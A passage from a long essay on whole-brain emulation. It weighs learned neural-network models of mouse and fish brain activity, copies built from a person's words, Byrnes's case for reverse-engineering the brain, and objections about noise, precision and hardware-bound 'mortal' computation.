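Wang and colleagues applied the core to the mouse studied by MICrONS, a project that recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. The median score in each of the 14 recordings was between 0.58 and 0.76. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so the model captured roughly 34% to 58% of what a perfect model could have predicted. That is impressive for a model of cortex, but an emulation of a mouse with this accuracy would be rather unreliable.

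This network is also limited because none of its neurons affects any other. Each neuron's prediction comes directly from the core, so deleting one neuron from the model leaves the other predictions unchanged, whereas deleting a neuron from a mouse would change the input to every cell it connects to. The model can therefore reproduce the activity of thousands of cells without including any of their effects on each other, which makes it a simulation of those cells rather than an emulation.

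Such a simulation can still be useful to scientists. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* trained a network on mouse neurons' responses to 5,100 photographs, used it to design new images, and showed those images to the same neurons. Researchers can try far more images on a network than on a living mouse, then check the results against the real neurons.

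### What the hidden units do

A supporter of distillation might hope that a network trained to match the brain's outputs would develop hidden units, the units between its input and output, that work like the brain's own cells. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) tested this on Wang and colleagues' model in *Manifolds and Modules*. They showed the model moving stripes, lines and dots, and recorded how each hidden unit responded over time, as a physiologist would with neurons. They thought the early layers might resemble the retina, and the later, recurrent layers, which carry information from one moment to the next, might resemble cortex.

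The resemblance was poor. The early layers contained a group of units that responded strongly to everything, and the retina has no such group. Bertram and colleagues traced these units to padding, the blank border that this type of network adds around a picture so it can process the edges. The recurrent layers were better at telling the stimuli apart, but their activity was more tangled than activity in a mouse's retina or cortex. In the readout, units fell into many separate clusters, and units within a cluster responded almost identically, whereas real cells of one type vary more. The model seemed to match real neurons mostly at its last step, by adding together many of these specialised responses.

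Bertram and colleagues conclude that such models may have more in common internally with other AI models than with brains. They studied only one model, with a limited set of stimuli, so a different design might come closer to the brain. Still, theirs was among the best available models of mouse visual cortex, and it predicted well without being brain-like inside. This is a problem for the claim that distillation recovers the original structure, though the commenter said only that it recovers some of it. How much it recovers may not matter for a purely functional copy.

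### Forecasting a whole fish brain

The visual cortex is a small part of a mouse's brain, but researchers can record most of a larval zebrafish's brain at once because the fish is transparent. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in one fish for about two hours while showing it nine kinds of visual display. In their forecasting test, a model receives either the last four seconds or the last four minutes of activity and must predict each neuron's activity over the next half minute.

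Two simple guesses served as baselines for the models. The first is that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The second is that it will respond as it did, on average, when the same display appeared before. Most of the models beat both guesses overall. But when models were given only four seconds of activity, fewer than half of the runs (53 of 120) beat the second guess at the end of the half-minute prediction.

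Given four minutes of activity, one of the simplest models did about as well as the most elaborate ones, even though it predicted each neuron only from that neuron's own past and ignored the other 71,720. Neurons drive one another, so the models that received data from the whole brain should have had an advantage. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that those models used the extra information poorly. Errors also tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably contributes to learning and memory, which an upload would need to reproduce accurately.

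These were the benchmark's first results, and Lueckmann and colleagues can't say how much better a model could do, because brains are partly random and even a perfect model would make some errors. Each frame of the recording covers about 0.9 seconds, while a spike lasts around a millisecond, so a model could score perfectly without capturing the timing of individual spikes. The team is mapping the wiring of the same fish, which will let modellers build the real connections into their networks before training them.

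Recordings like these don't exist for people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and note that single-neuron recordings in humans are made only in clinical settings and cover only tiny regions. Anyone who wanted to copy a person by training a model would have to rely mostly on the person's behaviour, and language is the easiest behaviour to collect in quantity.

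### Copies made from a person's words

One theme of Branwen's 2024 *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* is that writing has become a form of self-preservation now that language models exist. A model can absorb a person's writings in two ways, which differ in where the representation of the person is stored.

One way to make an upload is to train an existing language model further on a person's writings. The person is then spread across the model's weights, mixed with everything the model learned from other people's text, so nobody could identify which weights hold, for example, her opinion of her brother.

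The other way is to leave the weights alone and give the model a long description before each conversation, with facts about the person's life, her memories and opinions, and samples of how she talks. People sometimes call this sideloading. Everything specific to the person is then ordinary text, which she could check and correct herself. Of the four things a running model needs, the input and the state would contain the person, and the parameters would not be specific to anyone.

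This makes a sideloaded copy unusually easy to read, but the weights that interpret the description are still as hard to read as those of any other language model. If the description says that she is impatient with her brother, the model will produce impatience as it appears in the writings of millions of other people, and the text won't explain how the model gets from that sentence to a particular sharp remark.

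Both kinds of copy face Zanichelli and colleagues' argument that a diary contains too little information to specify its writer's brain. A rough calculation shows how large the shortfall is. Suppose somebody produces 20,000 words a day for 80 years and a device records every one. At six bytes a word:

20,000 × 365 × 80 × 6 bytes ≈ 3.5 gigabytes

The smallest of the earlier estimates for a list of a human brain's connections was 525 terabytes, which is 150,000 times larger than a complete transcript of a life. The transcript therefore couldn't determine the brain.

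The transcript might still determine a good deal of the person. Two brains could differ at many synapses and behave in nearly the same way. A language model has also already learned a lot about people in general, so the transcript only has to supply how one person differs from what the model would predict. The calculation rules out recovering the database from the words, but it doesn't show how good an imitation could get.

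The argument is stronger when applied to particular memories. For example, a woman who was bitten by a dog when she was four might never mention the bite, though her diary shows her crossing the street to avoid dogs. A model trained on the diary could learn this habit, but if asked where it came from, the model could give only an invented reason or none. Better training could not fix this, because the bite isn't in the data. If the memory had not affected her writing, the model would not learn the habit either.

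Another commenter under Byrnes's essay thought that a language model trained on everything he had ever said could imitate him "for a good long while" without thinking the way he does. Testing whether the model can imitate him is easier than testing whether it thinks the way he does.

Recording the brain directly would only reduce the difficulty. A memory stored in the strengths of connections affects a neuron's activity only when something activates it, so a recording may miss any memory that stays dormant throughout. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recordings in every species they surveyed are at least a hundred to a thousand times shorter than the animal's life.

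### Whether more data closes the gap

Supporters of learned weights can reply that these models are all new and have been trained on too little data. Language models improved greatly as their training sets grew, and perhaps brain models will too. The largest test so far supports part of this idea. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice, over 323 sessions. They trained networks to predict one second of activity from various combinations of other information. The table gives the correlation between prediction and recording for a network with 5 million weights, trained on either 8 sessions or all 323.

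| Information given to the network | 8 sessions | 323 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The previous second of activity | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| The previous second of activity, and the video | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Activity of 256 other neurons | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Activity of 256 other neurons, and the video | 0.27 | 0.35 |

More data raised the correlations every time, but forty times as many sessions raised them by only 0.03 to 0.08. These scores are not corrected for noise, so even a perfect model would score below 1, and they are not directly comparable with the scores for Wang and colleagues' model.

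Making the network bigger helped up to about 80 million weights and hardly at all after that. Trained on all the sessions, a network with 300 million weights scored 0.37 on the last task in the table, the same as one with 80 million. Willeke and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual pattern in AI, where datasets are huge and progress comes mainly from larger models. They infer that brain models are short of data, and suggest that larger and richer datasets might produce sudden new abilities, as they say happened with language models. That suggestion rests on an analogy, and their own curves show steady improvement with no jump.

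They also suspect that their videos weren't varied enough. Variety may matter more than the amount of data, and the two-unit memory from the opening section shows why. Suppose somebody records that memory for years but only gives it two-step inputs, to one unit at a time. Whenever the memory switches in these recordings, both units are briefly on while the input is still present. The recordings never show what happens if the input stops while both units are on. A network could therefore predict every recording perfectly and still be wrong about a one-step input, which wipes the memory. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, but a single recording with a one-step input would.

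For a person, the equivalent of the short input might be a bereavement, a new language or a first day in prison. More data narrows the gap when it includes situations that test what the model hasn't yet learned, but most recordings of a person's life are of ordinary days.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, compare a weather forecast based on the statistics of previous days with one based on a detailed simulation of atmospheric currents. The two might give similar predictions, but Linssen and Koene expect a more detailed mechanistic model to generalise better to new conditions that nobody had adjusted it for.

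The general argument is reasonable, although weather is a risky example. Lueckmann and colleagues name a weather-forecasting benchmark as a recent success because it sped up the development of machine-learning forecasts. Wang and colleagues' network predicted responses to new kinds of image, even though it contains no mechanism in Linssen and Koene's sense. But an upload would have to cope with far bigger changes than new images shown to the same neurons in the same sort of experiment, with a mouse passively watching a screen.

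### How a weight differs from a synapse

People often describe a network's weights as artificial synapses. Both determine how strongly one unit affects another, and experience sets many of their values. But an animal's experience partly determines the strength of its synapses, while it affects the weights of a fitted model only indirectly, through the recordings of the animal that the model is trained to match.

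If a database lists a synapse's strength as 0.62 and the true value is 0.31, the entry is wrong, and a better measurement would correct it. A single trained weight can't be wrong in this way, because it doesn't correspond to anything in the brain that could be measured. Changing it might still improve the model's predictions.

Hidden units are also interchangeable. Take a network with one layer of hidden units, whose output is

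y = a₁φ(b₁x) + a₂φ(b₂x) + … + aₙφ(bₙx)

where x is the input, φ is some fixed function, and each hidden unit has an incoming weight b and an outgoing weight a. Swapping the weights of units 1 and 2 only changes the order of the sum, so y stays exactly the same. With 100 hidden units, there are about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings, and every one gives a different file with identical behaviour. Someone could also shuffle the rows of a brain database, but each row would still refer to a cell that once sat in a particular place. A hidden unit refers to nothing outside the network.

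In the second stage of lo-fi uploading, the hypernetwork has to learn which weights go with which brain. This is difficult because two training runs on the same mouse would generally end with different weights, so there is no single right answer to learn. A shared, frozen core could solve this problem. If every mouse uses the same core, the features always come in the same order, and each neuron's 512 readout weights mean the same thing from one mouse to the next. The hypernetwork would then only need to predict those weights from the neuron's anatomy.

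Some evidence suggests that anatomy and readout weights are related. Wang and colleagues used a neuron's weights to predict which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to, with 32% accuracy (9% by chance), and which area of visual cortex it was in, with 68% accuracy (25% by chance). A neuron's depth affects the quality of its recording, which could have revealed its type, but the weights still improved the predictions after they accounted for depth. The hypernetwork would have to predict weights from anatomy instead, and would need to be much more accurate than 32%.

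A shared core also limits how much an individual can differ from others. Each neuron can have its own mixture of the 512 features, but all the mice share the same features. This arrangement suits visual cortex because mice see in much the same way. It is much less suited to memories, since a person's memory of her wedding is unlikely to be a new mixture of features she shares with strangers.

The files could be fairly small. Willeke and colleagues' networks store 128 numbers to identify each neuron, or nearly 300 million numbers for 2.3 million neurons. That is over three times the number of weights in their 80-million-weight network. If 128 numbers were enough for each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, the list would take up 44 terabytes at four bytes per number, less than a tenth of the smallest estimate for the connections. Nobody has shown that 128 would be enough. The figure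 comes from mice watching screens, and the numbers describe how a neuron responds but not which other neurons it affects.

A network's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use, while synapses keep changing. A language model with frozen weights can still adapt during a conversation, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. An upload's owners could keep training it on its new experiences, but the training program would determine how it learned, and it might learn different lessons than the person would have. Copying the person's way of learning would require training data that shows them learning over months or years.

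Finally, a weight is one number, whereas a synapse is a small chemical system that changes at its own pace. Linssen and Koene list many processes that affect how neurons compute and how synapses change, including signals that travel backwards across the synapse, chemical changes to proteins, and genes that switch on and off. Byrnes gives the example of an animal that eats something, feels sick hours later and avoids the food from then on. A new taste starts two chemical processes in certain neurons of the cortex that last about three and eight hours, which presumably allows the brain to link the later sickness to the taste. He also describes synapses in the thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain, that each join three neurons instead of two.

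In principle, a large enough neural network could use many weights and hidden units to reproduce what one synapse does, as long as the effect appears in its training data. Wang and colleagues fitted their models of new mice to at most 76 minutes of video, which is too short to capture an effect that takes eight hours.

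## The view that an upload would be a readable program with learned contents

Byrnes sees slow chemistry like this as one reason researchers will have to reverse-engineer the brain before they can emulate it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he describes this as working out what the brain's parts do for the animal and how they do it. Researchers could then write the brain's learning methods as an ordinary program and load it with what one person had learned.

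He often spends whole days on questions like this. For instance, certain neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex have receptors for the hormone oxytocin, and he wants to know how those receptors help the mouse. He thinks there are hundreds or even thousands more such questions.

### Two imagined listings

Byrnes contrasts the two kinds of upload by imagining their source code. Without reverse engineering, a line might state that neuron 782384364 has properties A.28, B.572, C.37 and so on, and that it connects to neuron 935783951 through a synapse of type Z.58. Such code is the same brain database as before, except that it contains labels instead of measurements.

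The code of an upload made by reverse engineering would look like "an unusually complicated ML [machine learning] source code repository". It would contain learning algorithms that a person could follow, and variables with names such as "value function", "prediction error vector" and "immune system status vector". The algorithms would start from trained models extracted from a scan of the person's brain. The models' parameters would be "giant illegible databases of numbers" that would hold the person's experiences, beliefs and desires.

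Two of those names come from a family of learning rules, the simplest of which fits on one line:

value ← value + rate × (reward − value)

The value is the reward that the learner expects from some action, and the bracket is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. If the learner expects 0.5, receives 1 and has a learning rate of 0.2, the error is 0.5 and the new value is 0.6. A reader can see what this line does and what doubling the rate would do. The 0.6 is learned content, and it is easy to understand here because it belongs to one named action, but a brain has an enormous number of learned quantities, all unlabeled.

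So even if Byrnes is right, only part of his program would be readable, and most of what distinguishes one person from another would be in the unreadable part. The database proposal divides an upload similarly, but its short program explains only how neurons work, while Byrnes's would explain how people learn and what they are born wanting.

Both routes begin with a human connectome and as much other data as possible, and Byrnes thinks this is the hard, slow and expensive step. In his account, reverse engineers would then work out the algorithms, notice what the scan had missed, and go back to measure it.

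### What the examples show

Byrnes's most helpful example is how mothers release milk during suckling. Oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes, and each burst sends a pulse of the hormone into the blood, which triggers the release. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked the cells, so nobody could say what synchronised them. Byrnes takes the history from a book by Gareth Leng, whose group was among those that worked on the problem for decades. In Leng's 2008 computer model, the cells coordinate by releasing oxytocin and other signalling chemicals from their dendrites, which in a textbook neuron only receive signals.

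Byrnes points out that somebody who only wanted the result could write a single instruction to release a pulse every few minutes during suckling. But that instruction has the same weakness as *it remembers the last input*, because nobody could use it to predict what would happen if a drug blocked one of the chemicals. The researchers were also missing a fact about cells, which is that these dendrites release hormone. A thorough enough survey of the cells might have found it without anyone thinking about milk. Because the researchers knew about the milk, they could tell that their list of facts was incomplete when no model built from it produced the pulses. Modellers working on a patch of cortex with no known function would get no such warning.

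Delayed taste aversion raises a similar problem about time, since it doesn't form if the sickness comes within minutes or after a few days. Byrnes says that researchers who tested the relevant neurons assuming that only the last few seconds mattered might find that their data made no sense. Longer experiments seem to be enough to solve this without a theory of taste, but researchers are much more likely to try a five-hour gap if they know what the cells are for.

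Byrnes suspects that a brain may have about as many kinds of neuron and synapse as kinds of circuit. Supporters of the database route may assume that it has far fewer, which would make the parts easier to describe than the circuits are to explain. His example is the thalamus, where some synapses join three neurons, one of them "backwards", with a dendrite that sends signals. He suspects that many other parts are equally weird, but one example can't establish that. Even if he is right, equal numbers would only remove the database route's advantage, without giving one to his own route.

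Byrnes's examples from inside the cell concern how modellers would know when they had measured enough. Neurons may store some information by changing which genes are active in the nucleus. Astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, switch genes on and off in a daily rhythm that influences when an animal moves around. Byrnes believes that most learning happens at synapses, but he doesn't think the effect of gene activity is negligible, and he isn't sure anybody can measure it in slices of human brain. Modellers who don't know what gene activity does can only run their simulation and check how it behaves. If the behaviour is wrong, they have "a bad model and no clue how to fix it". Somebody who understood the role of gene activity could judge how much leaving it out would affect the simulation, and perhaps find a simpler substitute.

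This seems to be his best general point, and the fly model gives it some support. Shiu and colleagues knew that their model had missed the roles of two cell types because experiments had already shown how those cells affect feeding. But knowing a cell's effects is much less than knowing the fly's algorithms.

The last of these examples concerns receptors, the molecules through which a cell detects chemical signals. Ionotropic receptors let charged atoms through at once, which is easy to model. Metabotropic receptors start a chain of reactions inside the cell. Byrnes, who says he is no expert, understands that this chain can have almost any effect over almost any length of time, including changing the rules by which synapses strengthen. A bottom-up model would presumably need to include all these chains, which would take a great deal of laboratory work. Reverse engineers would have to do most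 of it too, because they can hardly find out what a receptor is for without finding out what it does.

### Characterising a part without knowing its purpose

One commenter replied to Byrnes that "understanding each piece but not the whole" is enough to emulate a brain. Robin Hanson, an economist whom Byrnes quotes at length, reaches the same conclusion by arguing that evolution keeps the brain's signals largely separate from the rest of its chemistry.

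Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, gave a more practical version in an interview with Muehlhauser. His method is to draw a box around part of the brain, decide which incoming and outgoing signals matter, and find a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. Engineers call this system identification. With an unknown chip, they would record the ones and zeros and ignore the heat. Koene criticises the Oxford roadmap for concentrating on scans of structure and leaving this problem out. As evidence that the method works, he cites Ted Berger's prosthesis for the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, which uses functions fitted to patterns of spikes.

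Berger's functions take the form of a Volterra series. It predicts the output y at time t from past inputs x, taken first one at a time, then in pairs, then in larger groups:

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(a) x(t−a) + Σ Σ k₂(a,b) x(t−a) x(t−b) + …

Here a and b are delays, and modellers fit every k to recordings. The formula includes nothing about the tissue's function, but the number of k's depends on how far back the sums go. With steps of one millisecond and a memory of one second, there are 1,000 single delays and about 500,000 pairs. With a memory of eight hours, which the taste example would require, there are 28.8 million single delays and about 4 × 10¹⁴ pairs, roughly as many as a human brain has synapses. Nobody could fit that many k's. A modeller who already knew about the two slow chemical processes would keep the short sums and add two slowly fading variables.

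A black box like this therefore becomes practical only after somebody has learned something about its contents. That supports a good deal of Byrnes's position, but the knowledge required is about mechanisms, and his argument needs the stronger claim that people must know what the mechanisms are *for*. His examples show that purpose is an excellent guide to finding mechanisms, but not that it is the only one. Koene's interview suggests that the two positions aren't sharply distinct. He asks whether making a good model of something already counts as understanding it, and observes that biologists increasingly treat it that way.

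The same commenter noticed that Byrnes's route has its own weakness, which is that a program that keeps only what its programmers consider important may omit something they never recognised. If two people differ in some chemical process that the programmers dismissed as routine maintenance, their uploads would lose that difference, and it is hard to see how anyone would discover the loss by reading the program.

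### The genome as source code

Byrnes also argues from the size of the genome that the readable part would be manageable. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must specify the brain's algorithms and also build everything else in the brain and body. He infers that reverse engineers would have to explain at most hundreds or low thousands of functional components. On this view, the genome is something like the source code for a newborn's brain, and an adult's memories are data the brain has gathered since birth.

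The size of the genome supports part of the picture. It has about 3 billion letters, and each takes two bits because there are four possible letters:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

Even the smallest estimate for a list of a human brain's connections is 700,000 times the size of the genome, so the genome can't contain that list. It must contain rules for growing a brain, while experience and chance determine the rest. Chance complicates Byrnes's division into readable design and learned contents, because accidents of growth are neither designed nor learned, and a copy of the person might still need them.

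The gene argument supports the database route just as much, because the genes that specify the brain's algorithms also specify its kinds of neuron, synapse and receptor. If the small number of genes keeps the list of algorithms short, it should keep the list of parts short too. And the number of genes only loosely limits what they can do together, since 20,000 genes make nearly 200 million pairs, and the genes in any pair might interact.

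A short description can also be harder to read than a long one. Compressing a text file, for example, makes it shorter but unreadable. Programmers who want others to understand their code keep separate jobs in separate places and give things names, but genomes evolved without selection for readability. One gene can act in the liver and in several kinds of neuron, with effects that depend on which other genes are active there. Someone with the complete sequence of a genome might not find any distinct section responsible for learning from disappointment.

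Even a rule that anyone can read may produce something that nobody can summarise. In a well-known example called Rule 30, a row of cells is on (1) or off (0), and at every step each cell looks at itself and its two neighbours:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its two values is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Starting from a single 1, the next rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, and nobody knows a general way to predict it without running the rule. A genome is far longer than this rule and works through chemistry, so there is even less reason to expect that reading it would explain the resulting brain.

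The brain's learning methods may still be readable, but counting genes can't establish that. Better evidence would be a working program, short enough to follow, that learns as a person or an animal does.

### Programs found automatically

Researchers have begun to use AI to search for such programs. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch, a tool in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the ones that score best. They scored each program by how well it predicted the choices of humans, rats or fruit flies that were learning which of several options gave rewards. For each species, the search found programs that predicted these choices better than the best existing model.

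Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* that a simple neural network still predicted the rats' behavior significantly better than the discovered programs did. The programs improved when the prompt described the data and suggested a type of learning model, so some of their readable structure may have come from the people who wrote the prompts.

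Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, closed most of the gap in accuracy, but with programs that were hard to read. Using five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies, they first searched for programs that were accurate, without regard to readability. The resulting programs did about as well as neural networks overall, though significantly worse on the human data. The programs were written in Python, with comments and sensible variable names, but were so long and repetitive that a person would struggle to follow them. Their Halstead effort, a rough measure of the work a programmer needs to understand code, was about 13 times higher than that of models scientists had written by hand.

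A second search looked for simpler programs that stayed above a set level of accuracy. The simplest needed about 59% of the effort of the handwritten models and could fit on a page. Of the 58 programs tested, 54 still predicted significantly better than the handwritten models, but accuracy fell as the programs became simpler. Kasenberg and colleagues readily understood the simplest programs but often could not fully understand the most accurate of the simplified ones.

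Reading the discovered programs still led to a finding about how people choose. In one task, people chose repeatedly among four options and received between 1 and 100 points each time. The learning rule given earlier moves an option's value only part of the way towards the latest reward, so older rewards continue to count in its favour. The discovered programs could instead overwrite the chosen option's value with the latest reward and let the other options' values drift towards the recent average. Suppose somebody chooses option A twice and gets 90 points, then 40. Overwriting leaves A's value at 40, whatever the first reward was. But the 90 has raised the average, and with it the values of the other three options, so the person is more likely to switch than if the first reward had been 10. When Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data, they found that people were indeed more likely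 to repeat a choice if its latest reward was high, and more likely to switch if its earlier rewards were high.

Researchers can also extract a readable rule from trained weights. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fitted very small networks to the choices of individual monkeys, rats, mice and people, in six tasks and eight datasets. In every task, these networks predicted choices better than handwritten models with the same number of state variables. The best networks for the animals often had only one or two units, few enough for a researcher to graph how each reward changes the state. The graph for one monkey showed that when an option gave no reward, its value drifted towards the value of the other option, whereas in standard models it fades towards zero. When the researchers added this rule to a handwritten model, the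 model predicted choices nearly as well as the two-unit network.

These networks have few state variables but many parameters. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in a typical handwritten model. It needed 500 to 3,000 choices from each subject before it predicted better than the handwritten models. Training a large network on all the subjects first, then using it to train the small ones, reduced this to 350 in one task. The best networks for people had 5 to 20 units, even though the tasks offered at most six actions. Ji-An and colleagues call some of their improvements numerically modest and say the method may be hard to scale to more complex tasks.

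A readable program can also predict well for the wrong reasons. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, warn that a generated program may predict a choice by using outcomes that the person hadn't yet seen. They built a filter to reject such programs. They also address identifiability, or whether only one explanation fits the measurements. Suppose a program's choices depend only on the product of two numbers, a person's sensitivity to reward and how consistently she picks the better option. Settings of 2 and 3 then give the same behaviour as 1 and 6, so neither number alone describes her.

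Different whole programs can also produce the same behaviour. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied people's wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. A language model edited a correct program for each puzzle, and the researchers kept any version that produced exactly the wrong answer a person had given. They reproduced 49% of the wrong answers this way, usually with more than one program for each. They say that such a program represents a rule the person may have applied, not how the person arrived at it. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, similarly warn that programs based on 411 people's games of rock-paper-scissors may not match the causes of the players' behaviour.

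All these programs are simulations until somebody finds the same steps in a brain. They are somewhat encouraging for Byrnes's view, because parts of learning have short descriptions that people can follow and use to make new predictions. But a person playing a game for points uses very little of what she knows, and even there the most accurate programs were the hardest to read. Byrnes's program would also have to cover language, hunger, fear and friendship.

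### Copying, running and editing

Even an opaque file would give its owner a lot of power, because the owner could copy it, run it faster, pause it, return to an earlier save and decide what it experiences. Byrnes imagines an uninterpretable "binary blob" that perfectly simulates one very smart and nice adult and mostly just breaks if somebody changes random bits. He would like to have one because his main worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do things like groundbreaking scientific research. Many sped-up copies of that adult could take their time working out how to build AGI safely.

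A readable program would allow all of this, but it would also let people change the mind. Somebody might train a new mind with ten times as many neurons in its cortex, or replace the usual innate drives with a drive to maximise share price. Byrnes expects some people to answer that "we" would stick to the safe uses, but he asks who "we" are. A secret project with good internal controls might manage it, but its methods would be hard to keep secret for long, and once somebody published them, others would try all sorts of things. He thinks the world would have uploads for at most a couple of years before somebody built brain-like AGI that was not a copy of anyone. He therefore wishes he could believe in the blob, but he doesn't think anybody can make one without first understanding the brain.

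The enlarged mind in his example would need only the readable half of an upload, because its makers would train it from scratch, without anyone's memories. The danger he describes therefore comes from knowing how brains learn, and would exist even if nobody ever finished uploading a person.

Editing somebody who already exists would be harder. An engineer might find the rate at which a woman learns from disappointments and halve it, but removing her fear of dogs would be more difficult because the fear would be somewhere in the illegible numbers. Those numbers would also have developed under her original drives, so changing her drives might leave her with decades of habits that didn't suit the new ones.

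The opaque file may be less safe than Byrnes suggests, at least if it is a brain database. His blob breaks when somebody tampers with it, whereas the simulated fly brain tolerated a change to every one of its connections. An owner could try thousands of crude changes and keep whichever made the upload work harder, without understanding why. One commenter asked what would happen if a company changed hands and the buyers tried to improve its upload this way. He wondered whether the upload would be protected by the "Algernon argument", the idea that evolution would already have made any simple change that improved the brain. That protection looks weak against changes to size or energy use, because evolution had to build a brain that could run on food and fit through a birth canal, and an upload in a data centre has neither limit.

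Being unreadable wouldn't protect the upload from its owner either. Another commenter feared that people would torture copies, which they could do without understanding the code. Byrnes agrees that this would be bad but ranks it low among the likely causes of vast suffering, because he presumes that most uploads would do economically useful work and would do it better when they felt good.

A readable program could also be made unreadable. The commenter who asked about the company proposed that an AI could reverse-engineer the brain and scramble the resulting upload, after which people would delete the AI. This would produce the opaque blob Byrnes discusses, provided that nobody had kept a copy of the readable version.

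## The view that a mind cannot be separated from its brain as a file

The proposals so far differ on what an upload's files would contain, but they all assume that running the right files would produce a working copy of a mind. Some philosophers and scientists doubt that any stored description of a brain could do this, even with a machine to run it.

People who hold this view may be making any of three claims: that there is no level of detail below which a model of the brain can safely leave things out, that what a brain computes depends on the material it is made of, or that even a copy that behaved exactly like the original would feel nothing.

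Different claims about uploading are easy to confuse because the same fact can seem to support several of them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a paper that classifies objections to digital consciousness, discusses the neuron doctrine, the idea that spikes are the only brain activity needed to explain thought. Critics of the doctrine say that other activity matters too. They might mean that the brain's computation is too complex for a digital computer, that its physical material matters in itself, or only that a program has to include more than spikes, which is no objection to uploading.

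### Whether the detail ever stops

Sandberg and Bostrom concede in the roadmap that emulation depends on scale separation. They consider atoms a likely stopping point in the search for a low enough level, though a very demanding one. They think it very unlikely that an emulation would need quantum computation, because quantum states in neurons should break down about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons operate. In practice, then, the first claim is that the files would have to be impossibly large, like the roadmap's list of every molecule.

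A subtler version of the claim is about precision. Voltages and connection strengths in the brain vary continuously, but a digital file stores each value to a limited number of digits. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, accepts that a computer could in principle host a mind but thinks the lost digits might matter.

The roadmap's answer is the same as its answer about chaos, that errors smaller than the brain's own noise make no practical difference. When a file stores a quantity in M bits, the ratio of the signal to the rounding error is about

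20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels

so each extra bit adds six decibels, which halves the error. Suppose a neuron's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts. Fourteen bits divide that range into 16,384 steps of about 6 microvolts each. Sandberg and Bostrom put the background noise in electrical recordings from the brain at tens of microvolts, so two bytes would probably be plenty.

Shores replies with what he calls an "argument for noise". He cites a 1991 study by A. F. Murray in which noise helped neural networks learn by shifting their connections to new values, and analog noise helped more than digital noise. Shores infers that an emulation needs continuous variation. But a digital program can add noise too, in arbitrarily small steps. If two connection strengths differ by much less than the noise, their effects are practically indistinguishable, so it is hard to see what a network would gain from having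 both available.

Shores also worries about the kind of noise. Brains show pink noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, and he follows the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot in classing it as "wild". In wild randomness, extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts, and an event's effects can return unpredictably much later. This seems to be a reason to choose the random number generator carefully. A program can make pink noise by adding many random signals, some changing within milliseconds and others drifting over hours.

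Shores gives the example of a slot machine. An exact copy would pay out on the same pulls as the original, which seems wrong for a machine meant to be unpredictable. A copy that produced its own random results would soon have a different history. He suggests that an emulated person might likewise diverge from the original and perhaps become somebody else.

The softer standard of emulation already allows for such drift. If a woman's neurons had fluctuated differently last night, she might have had a different idea this morning, and nobody would call her a different person. An emulation could be more repeatable than a brain. Its files could include the seed, the number that starts a random number generator, so anyone could rerun the same day with the same inputs and get exactly the same thoughts.

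The reply from noise applies only to rounding errors in the quantities a model includes, and can't show that a process the model leaves out is unimportant. Small errors can also add up if they always point the same way. Suppose noise moves a connection strength up or down by about 1 unit at each step, while a flaw in the model always adds 0.01. After n steps, the noise has typically moved the strength by √n units and the flaw by 0.01n. Both equal 100 at 10,000 steps, and after that the flaw has the larger effect. Voltages leak back towards their resting value, so errors in them would fade, but a connection that stores a memory for decades might keep accumulating errors.

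If the first claim is right, the files need more data, possibly far more than anyone could collect. That could make the project impossible in practice, but it gives no reason to think that a sufficiently detailed file would fail.

### Learning that works on only one machine

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described a different obstacle in 2022. He called ordinary software "immortal" because the same program or weights can run on another copy of the hardware. He proposed computers that would instead learn to exploit the quirks of their own circuits. What such a computer learned would be useless on any other machine, so he called this mortal computation, writing that "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*).

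Suppose an analog chip has to multiply a signal by 1.2. The chip has a connection with an adjustable setting, but because of a manufacturing flaw, the connection delivers only 0.8 times that setting. Training doesn't need to measure the flaw, because it adjusts the setting until the output is right. This happens at 1.5, since 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. A file that stores the 1.5 is right only for this chip. If somebody copies the number to a second chip, whose connection delivers 1.1 times its setting, that chip multiplies the signal by 1.65.

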